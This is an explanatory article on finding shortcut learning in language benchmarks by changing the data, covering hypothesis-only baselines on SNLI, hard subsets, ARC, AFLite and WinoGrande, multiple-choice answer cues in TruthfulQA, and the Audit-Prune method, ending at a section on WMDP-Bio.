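# Changing the data to expose shortcuts in language benchmarks: hard subsets, new splits, unanswerable questions and contrast sets

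## What a shortcut is and why a random split hides it

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. People read that score as a measure of a skill, such as reading comprehension or logical inference. The score is misleading when a model can get the right answers with a *shortcut*, a decision rule that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not the skill the dataset's makers wanted to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It gives the example of a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token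 visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Some methods for finding shortcuts examine the model, for example by tracing which words drove a prediction. Others change the data instead, by dropping easy questions, splitting the data differently between training and testing, adding questions that have no answer, or rewording a question slightly so that its right answer changes. Researchers need these methods because models are usually tested on a random sample of the same data, where a model that uses a shortcut can score as well as one that has the skill.

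### Training set, test set and random split

A model learns from a *training set*, where it sees each item with its answer. Researchers then test it on a *test set* of items they kept back. In a *random split*, they collect one pool of items and assign each one to a set at random. Testing on held-back items is meant to catch memorisation, since a model that had only stored the training items would get all of those right but do no better than guessing on the rest.

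A pattern that runs through the whole pool creates no gap between training and test accuracy. If a fixed rule gets 67% of the pool right, it will get about the same share of both the training set and the test set right, because the items are split at random. Any difference comes from sampling noise. This holds whatever the reason for the rule's success, so a model that learns the rule in training benefits just as much on the test set.

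Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. A test set from the same source has the same layout, so all three rules work there too. The simple neural network in the experiment had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners.

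The layout of those pictures is an *artifact*, a regularity in a dataset that a shortcut can use. Artifacts are often traces of how people wrote or sampled the items. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the term formally. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if an item *x* has some feature and 0 if it does not, and let *y* be the item's label. The feature is an artifact if *f*(*x*) and *y* correlate in the distribution that produced the dataset, but would not correlate in an ideal sample of the task itself. A shortcut, by contrast, belongs to the model, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues stress that a given model may or may not exploit a given artifact. The field uses these terms more loosely. For example, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) uses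 "shortcut" for the correlation in the data.

Reading through the items does little to reveal an artifact, because artifacts show only in the aggregate. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that people reason about examples one at a time, while a learning algorithm looks for patterns that recur across thousands. This difference also skews comparisons between models and people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) notes that systems can find spurious correlations between training and test items that human test-takers have no way to find, and counts this among the reasons to doubt claims that models had overtaken people on language benchmarks.

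### Sentence pairs that gave away their labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is a well-documented case. The task is to read two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decide how they are related. The label is *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 such pairs, about a hundred times more than earlier collections of its kind.

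To get so many pairs, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The labels were mostly sound. Later annotators relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of five judgments agreed in 98% of these.

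Bowman and colleagues put 10,000 pairs in the test set, 10,000 in a development set for tuning, and the rest in the training set. They kept each original caption in only one of the three sets, so the split was not quite random pair by pair. This stops a model from benefiting from a premise that was also in its training data. It doesn't address the hypotheses, which workers from the same pool wrote under the same instructions for all three sets.

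One way to test whether those hypotheses carry artifacts is to hide the premise. The task then makes no sense, so a model should do no better than the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. With three labels in nearly equal numbers, that is about a third. A model that sees only part of each item is a *partial-input baseline*. For NLI, that part is usually the hypothesis. For a multiple-choice test, it may be the answer options without the question, which gives the choices-only accuracy. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure, which is to choose the part to keep, cut every training and test item down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set.

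Two groups did this to SNLI at about the same time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor that draws its premises from several genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against a majority baseline of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on SNLI hypotheses and got 69.00%. They list accuracies of 78.2% for SNLI's original baseline, which used both sentences, and 89.3% for the best result published by 2018.

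Single words did much of the work. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*,

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label. In their count "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" pointed to contradiction in 88% of 108 cases, "tall" to neutral in 93% of 44, and "instrument" to entailment in 90% of 20. As a check they ran the same count on a dataset where the hypothesis-only model did no better than the majority baseline, and there the shares lay much closer to even.

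The words make sense if workers were trying to finish the task quickly. Captions mostly describe people doing things, so the easiest false caption says the person is asleep. A safe true caption replaces "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". A caption that might be true adds a detail or a motive. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions prompted some of these choices, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"). Length was also a clue to the label. Counting both words and punctuation marks, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. No single word was very frequent, which suggests that the workers had many habits and the classifier combined many weak cues.

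Each item can still be correct when the dataset contains a shortcut. "The man is sleeping" does contradict a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. The problem is that the dataset as a whole pairs mentions of sleep with the label "contradiction" far more often than the task requires.

Poliak and colleagues also tested nine other NLI datasets, and the hypothesis-only model clearly beat the majority baseline on six of the ten. In one dataset, built by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, the cue was grammar. Bad swaps had produced broken sentences, and of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, against 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled entailed. In another, the task is to decide whether someone or something in a sentence has a certain property. The model reached 86.57% without the premise, above the best published result of 80.6%, partly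 because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. That correlation also holds in the world, so it would survive in an ideal sample and would not count as an artifact by Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition. Poliak and colleagues treat it as a different kind of bias, "not strictly wrong" for language understanding, though it still lets a model skip the inference. A high partial-input score therefore does not by itself show a flaw in how the dataset was made.

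### Hypotheses that language models wrote

These older results come from classifiers that learned the task from each dataset's own training set. Dataset builders now often have language models write their items, which is cheaper than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this also removes the workers' habits from the data. They gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and all of its evaluation premises, and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the output.

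The artifacts were stronger in the machine-written hypotheses than in the human-written ones. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, according to the full figures in an earlier version of the work, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Ten well-chosen words gave more than 60% accuracy on each machine-written set but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is more than one in five, given 133,629 training pairs across three labels.

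The likely cause is that the models' hypotheses repeat the workers' patterns, with less variety. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on held-out human ones. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the prompt. "There" was in the prompt's example of a true caption, and 99% of its 16,707 appearances in Mistral's set were in pairs labeled entailment. Bad labels are not the cause, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

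The models in this experiment date from 2023, and newer ones might give different results. Proebsting and Poliak also deliberately studied raw output, whereas most projects filter what a model writes before publishing it, so the figures show what happens without quality control.

Dataset makers still run this check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21 and 29 with the premise hidden, where random guessing would score 33.3, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the models were trained on the reduced items, as in Feng and colleagues' procedure. A model that is only prompted with the hypothesis has had no chance to learn the dataset's regularities and may answer "neutral" most of the time. The problem also occurs outside NLI. *Evidence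 Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, classifiers that saw only the claim remained competitive with ones that also read the evidence.

### From partial inputs to changed data

Even a well-run partial-input baseline can miss an artifact. To show this, Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the combination determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral, with nine combinations in all. Each code word occurred equally often under every label, so neither one alone predicted the label, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either sentence. Real data contain milder artifacts that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect because they depend on both sentences. In SNLI, Gururangan and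 colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, but in only 0.2% of other pairs.

The hypothesis-only baseline also doesn't show how a model that sees both sentences reaches its answers. Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. The extra 18 points must come from the premise, but the other 70 might come from give-away words or from real inference, and the test score would be the same either way. Distinguishing the two requires a test on which they lead to different answers.

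Gururangan and colleagues grouped the SNLI test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong into a hard subset. They also suggested balancing the cues across labels. Ho and colleagues sort a further group of methods by whether they add to an item or edit it, and by whether the right answer changes. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field makes and uses datasets, discusses a visual question-answering benchmark whose makers redistributed existing items between training and test. The table orders these operations roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

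| Operation | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Which test items count towards the score | The text and answer of every item kept |
| Re-split | Which items serve for training and which for testing | The pool of items, with their text and answers |
| Add | The test gains new items, such as questions with no answer | The original items |
| Edit | A few words of a test item, and often its right answer | Most of the item's wording, its topic and its style |
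| Balance | How often a known cue occurs with each answer | The task and the set of possible answers |

Only the second of these is strictly a *re-split*, a new division of the same, unchanged items into training and test sets by a stated rule.

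## Selecting the hard questions in an existing test set

The smallest change to a test set is to score only some of its questions. Researchers run a weak model, often a partial-input baseline, on the test set and drop every item it gets right. They then score full models on the remaining items, the *hard subset*. A model that relies on the same cues as the weak model should do much worse on this subset than on the full test set, while a model that has the skill being tested should do about as well on both.

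That last expectation holds only if the remaining items are no harder for a model with the skill. They are often harder, and most disputes about the method concern this problem.

### The hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to divide the test items, calling those it got right Easy and the others Hard. They then trained three strong NLI models of the time, all of which read both sentences, on the original training sets and scored them on each part. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MultiNLI columns are for the test set whose genres match the training data, and results on the other MultiNLI test set are within about a point.

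| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts, and they point out that most of the correct answers were on Easy items. But two thirds of SNLI's test items are Easy, so even a perfect model would get most of its correct answers there. The gap between accuracy on Easy and Hard items is more informative.

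A simple calculation helps in reading that gap. Suppose a model follows the give-away cue on a share *r* of all items and works out the rest with accuracy *a*. The cue is always right on easy items and always wrong on hard ones, so

accuracy on easy items = *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*

accuracy on hard items = (1 − *r*)*a*

and the difference is *r*. For DIIN on SNLI this gives an *r* of about 21% and an *a* of about 92%. On this reading the model took the shortcut on a fifth of the items and did well on the others, which is a milder verdict than "rely heavily".

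The estimate is too high if the easy pairs are also easier for a model that compares the two sentences. This seems likely, since "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about almost any activity. The estimate is too low if the model also uses cues that the filter can't detect, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis, because those cues still work on the hard subset.

Selection can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of "no", a strong sign of contradiction in these datasets. If a filter removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. They therefore advise against simply dropping easy items from the training data. They also worry that a model trained without easy items would miss real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal.

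### The Challenge set of ARC

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used two simple programs that read the whole question as filters, instead of a partial-input model. Their dataset, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), has 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13.

One program was a search engine over a web corpus of 50 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). It looked up the question together with each answer option and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The other measured how strongly phrases in the question go with phrases in each option, using pointwise mutual information:

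PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the two phrases occur within ten words of each other in the corpus, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the phrases occurred independently. The program chose the option with the highest average over all pairs of phrases.

A question went into the Challenge Set if both programs got it wrong, and into the Easy Set otherwise. This produced 2,590 Challenge questions and 5,197 Easy questions. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is Easy because the fact that barometers measure air pressure appears in many sentences in the corpus. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is a Challenge question. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the corpus contains that fact, and "mineral" often occurs near the wrong options "mass" and "hardness".

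Clark and colleagues then tested seven other systems, including neural models adapted from ones that had done well on SNLI and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. None did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. The best scored 27.11%, compared with 25.02% for guessing, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. On the Easy Set, six of the seven scored between 50% and 63%.

One of the seven was the same search program running on a different corpus. It scored 20.26% on the Challenge Set, up from 1.02% with the original corpus (the 1.02% comes from partial credit for ties). But its accuracy across both test sets, weighted by their sizes, hardly changed, at about 50% with the original corpus and about 49% with the new one. The original version scored near zero on the Challenge Set only because its wrong answers had been used to select the questions.

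The *selection effect* is the drop in any system's score on items chosen because a similar system got them wrong, whether or not a shortcut is involved. Clark and colleagues note this effect in their other systems, nearly all of which began by retrieving sentences with a simple search and so tended to fail where the search program had failed. The exception, which worked from tables of science facts, had the smallest gap between the two sets, scoring 26.97% on the Challenge Set and 36.15% on the Easy Set, though it was also the weakest on the Easy Set. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, found that the ARC corpus often contained enough text to answer a Challenge question even when a simple search returned irrelevant sentences, so some of the difficulty lay in the search.

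Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 test items have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a perfect model scores 97%. If a filter removes the 900 items it gets right, and none of those is mislabelled, then 30 of the remaining 100 items are mislabelled and the perfect model scores 70%. A better filter leaves a set with a larger share of faulty or ambiguous items.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

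*Adversarial filtering* repeats the selection in rounds, each time removing the items that are easy for a chosen model. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite, a version that needs little computation, and used it to build the *WinoGrande* dataset.

WinoGrande is modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Such a pair is called a *twin*. Language models had reached about 90% on variants of the original set, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether shortcuts explained this. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 new questions in twin pairs, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. AFLite then filtered the valid questions.

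1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a fixed list of numbers, its *embedding*. For WinoGrande the model was RoBERTa, from 2019, and the part was 6,000 questions, which left 47,000.
2. Draw 10,000 of the remaining items at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings, and record its predictions for all the other items. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
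3. Give each item a *predictability score*, the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 items or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

The procedure needs little compute because the large model runs only once and linear classifiers are quick to train. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) justify the procedure in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They define the *representation bias* of a set of items as the expected accuracy of these classifiers on items they did not train on. Ideally, the filter would find the least biased subset of at least a given size, but there are too many subsets to check. Because a set's bias equals the average predictability score of its items, removing the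 most predictable items in each round is a reasonable approximation.

They tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The task was to tell apart points lying in concentric rings, which a linear classifier cannot do. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class. After AFLite removed many of those points, the linear classifier again performed poorly, but a more flexible one could still solve the task.

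In WinoGrande, AFLite kept 12,282 questions. One removed question that Sakaguchi and colleagues print is about a monkey that enjoyed playing with balls and ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", where "them" means the balls. A model can answer this by matching a positive word, "exciting", to the thing described positively. This pattern doesn't depend on any particular word, so a word count like the ones used on SNLI would probably miss it.

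RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set and people scored 94.0%. The human score limits how many of the remaining questions can be faulty or ambiguous. Given only the words near the blank it had to fill, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance.

The model scored 79.1% after training on all 40,938 training questions, including those that AFLite had rejected. When trained on only the 9,248 that passed the filter, it did no better than chance, whereas it scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 unfiltered questions. So the model had learned something from the rejected questions that also worked on the questions AFLite kept. That could be real knowledge of the kind Gururangan and colleagues worried about losing, or a cue that the filter had missed.

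Le Bras and colleagues have better evidence that filtering removes shortcuts, because it comes from test data that the filter did not select. They trained one RoBERTa model on all 550,000 SNLI pairs and another on the 182,000 that AFLite kept. They tested both on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. On pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, the model trained on filtered data scored higher in all three categories: 94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2%, and 38.5% against 21.7%. The smaller training set does not explain the gain, because training on a random sample of 182,000 pairs gave worse results than training on the full data. Results on other tests were mixed.

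Their main result is harder to interpret. Model accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, while human performance stayed high. But they filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the drop reflects both harder test items and the removal of easy items from training.

Later models have closed much of the gap on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports 91.2% for UNICORN, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and between 69.2% and 80.2% for the Llama 2 models. These systems are several generations old, and current ones probably score higher. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* does not accept the 91.2% as progress in commonsense reasoning, partly because many of the filtered sentences are not proper Winograd schemas. By its count, slightly more than half of the filtered questions have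 lost their twin (Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third). Twins guard against word association, because nearly the same words must lead to different answers, so AFLite weakened one protection while adding another. ARC's Challenge Set is also still used, both in English and in a machine translation into Italian, in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

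### How the choice of filter affects the ranking

People often use a hard subset to compare models, but the comparison is unfair if one of those models, or a closely related one, did the filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this unfairness in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. For SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, they used each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the AFLite filter and scored all 18 on each filtered set. They filtered only the evaluation data, so any drop in score came from the choice of test items and not from a change in training.

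Filtering with a stronger model made the test sets harder for nearly every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa, the strongest model in the study, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%).

When a copy of the same model had filtered the questions, the model being scored usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so they shared only their pretraining, but that was enough to give them similar weaknesses.

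The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter, especially on the two NLI datasets. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that a strong filter may leave items so hard that every model is close to guessing. In the second case, the scores are close together, here between 35% and 45%, and a few lucky answers can change the order. On the commonsense tests, the scores stayed well above chance, and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

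Phang and colleagues also checked how far the five people who labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI agreed. The items left after filtering had lower agreement than the full set, and agreement fell further as the filter got stronger. The researchers could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Scoring against the majority label makes little sense for an ambiguous item, and they suggest having models predict the distribution of human answers.

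Most of the 18 models were text encoders like BERT, and the study did not cover generative models such as GPT-3. The penalty arises because related models make similar mistakes. That is probably still true of current systems, though the size of the penalty may differ.

### Several filters, human checks and fresh runs

Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of filter models, so that no single model's weaknesses determine which items stay. This requires running more models, and it doesn't help with ambiguous items, which every filter they tried tended to keep, so people need to check those. At a minimum, researchers should not judge the difficulty of a filtered set by the score of the model that filtered it.

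*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) uses model failures and human checks to select its hard set. The benchmark has 6,232 problems in which a model must apply written rules on US taxes, airline baggage, immigration or housing. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried every problem twice by writing a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. A problem became a candidate for the hard set if any of the six attempts failed. People then removed noisy and ambiguous cases. Dou and colleagues kept 251 of the remaining problems as the hard set and returned the others to the training pool.

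Dou and colleagues wanted a small, affordable test that strong models had not already mastered, which is a different purpose from that of the SNLI subsets. They filtered the questions with strong models that read the whole problem, so a low score on the hard set is weak evidence that a model relies on shortcuts.

A problem needs only one failure in six attempts to become a candidate, so the hard set can contain problems that a filter model usually solves. If every attempt had an independent 90% chance of success, 47% of the problems would still become candidates. With worked examples in the prompt, o3 scored 90.8% on the baggage problems, but the best score by any of the eight general-purpose models on the tax calculations was 44.4%, also by o3.

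Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 shows why the choice of filter models matters. The older GPT-5.1 did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and prompt. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that stronger general reasoning does not carry over directly to their benchmark. The result may also have arisen because GPT-5.2 was one of the filters and GPT-5.1 was not. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the margins of error are often 15 points or more and all three filter models beat GPT-5.1 on the baggage problems with worked examples. It could be tested by rebuilding the hard set without GPT-5.2's attempts and checking whether the order changes.

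Running the model again corrects for a different part of the selection effect. A language model's output varies between attempts, so some questions enter a hard set through bad luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and fails 200 of them on its first run. Its original answers score 0% on those 200, but new answers would score about 80%, because the model failed by chance and the questions are no harder than the rest. New attempts don't correct for a lasting weakness that the scored model shares with the filter, as Phang and colleagues' experiment with separately trained copies shows.

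## Multiple-choice tests whose options give the answer away

The wrong options written for a multiple-choice test often differ from the right one, for example by being shorter or less carefully qualified. A model's choices-only accuracy, its score with the question hidden, can reveal such differences. With four options, a model that gains nothing from reading them should score about 25%.

Researchers measure choices-only accuracy in two ways. They can train a classifier on the options alone, as with the hypotheses of SNLI, which shows what cues the data contain. Or they can ask a language model that is already trained to pick an option without the question. The second result is harder to interpret, because the model might use what it learned in training to identify the one true statement among four, or infer the question from the options.

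A model can also beat 25% while ignoring what the options say, if it favours one position and the test puts the right answer there more than a quarter of the time. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) corrects for this by moving the right option into each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say, its accuracy across the four positions averages 25%, so anything above that comes from the content. The correction matters for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B picked option A for 92% of the items on a Ukrainian law exam with the questions hidden, so its score of 29.2% may reflect that preference rather than clues in the options.

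### TruthfulQA and its first repair

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It was designed for models to answer in their own words, and it includes several true and false reference answers per question to help graders, many of them paraphrases of each other. The multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one true option and usually four or five false ones. At first, researchers computed the probability a model assigned to each option separately and took the highest. Later, they commonly showed the model all the options at once, which lets it compare them.

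Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how much that comparison can reveal about the answer. Their first trick is to rule out any option that implies another, since only one can be right. For "Can water be turned into wine?", one option is "No" and three are versions of "Yes": miracles allow it, Jesus did it, and it can be done. If either of the first two "Yes" options were true, the third would be true too, so the trick rules out both. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the only "No".

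Their decision tree applies both tricks, then guesses among whichever set of remaining options is smaller. Based on Turner's own labelling of 256 questions, it would get 79.6% right with the question hidden, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Turner has since said that the 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a labelling error. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which options implied others and which was the odd one out, the tree scored 66.6%.

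TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question, one true and one false. They chose each false option by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true one in format and length. They also argued that older results were probably sound. If the extra options in the old version had given models hints, capable models should have scored higher on it, but nearly all the models they compared scored higher on the new one.

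That argument has a gap, because a guess succeeds half the time with two options and only about 22% of the time in the old version. Suppose a model uses the decision tree, at 66.6% accuracy, on a share *s* of the questions it can't answer, and guesses on the rest. It will do better on the old version only if

0.666*s* + 0.224(1 − *s*) > 0.5,

which means *s* has to be above about 62%. So the comparison is evidence against heavy use of the tricks, but a model could have used them fairly often without the comparison showing it.

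### Six surface features that predict the true answer

The two-option version stops both tricks, but its true and false answers still differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are on average, and how varied they are. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, to label single answers as true or false. They used the 790 questions that have a suitable false answer, and kept both answers to a question in the same set when they split the data for training and testing. Without the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%.

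Most of this comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the count of negations reduced accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature reduced it by less than a point. The cue is partly natural, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't make its answers so easy to guess.

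A more flexible classifier detects more of the cues in the answer options. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, scored 83% on the new TruthfulQA after training on the options alone.

The six features can also work on other benchmarks. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC is 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. The HaluEval QA score is so high mainly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the AUC is only 0.509.

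### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes pairs of answers until the six features no longer help much. For each pair *i* and feature *f*, let *d*(*i*, *f*) be the feature's value in the true answer minus its value in the false one, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Let *D*(*f*) be the average of *d*(*i*, *f*) over all pairs, and *w*(*f*) the weight the classifier gives the feature. The score of a pair is

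*b*(*i*) = Σ |*w*(*f*)| · |*d*(*i*, *f*)|,

where the sum includes only the features for which *d*(*i*, *f*) and *D*(*f*) have the same sign. A pair scores high if its answers differ in the same way as true and false answers generally do, on features the classifier relies on. If true answers contain more negations on average, a pair with a "No" in the true answer adds to its score, and a pair with the "No" in the false answer adds nothing for that feature.

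1. Train the classifier on all pairs and measure its AUC by cross-validation.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Retrain the classifier, recompute the scores and repeat from step 2 until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit. For the released version the limit was 0.53.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any whose return keeps the AUC within the limit. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

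Retraining matters because each removal changes which cues remain. When the researchers instead fixed the order of removal at the start, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

TruthfulQA-476 keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. On it, the classifier's accuracy is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.503 to 0.557, so a trace of the old pattern probably remains. When AFLite cut the data to the same size, the AUC was 0.603. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it selects pairs by the same measure used to compare the two methods. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that a low AUC is evidence only about these six features. A harder check would be to train a language model on the options of the remaining pairs, as was done for the 83% result.

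To see whether pruning changes how models compare, they ranked 14 open-weight models on the full set and on the 476 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Some of the change comes from having fewer questions. For 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, and 8% fell below 0.915. So the pruned set ranks models about as a random subset would. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a replacement test, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is more accurate. If some models had relied on the cues much more than others, removing the cues should have changed the order.

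New questions give better evidence. Using a language model, the researchers made 131 pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answer is a plain statement. They took nine classifiers built on the internal representations of existing language models and trained each one twice, once on all of TruthfulQA and once on the pruned set. Five did significantly better on the new pairs after training on the pruned set. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance, so it had probably not dropped the cues completely. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to style, none of the nine changed significantly.

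### The robust subset of WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is a four-option biology test that experts wrote to indirectly measure knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It covers related facts that are harmless in themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to check whether removing texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, so a model that uses this shortcut could look more knowledgeable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

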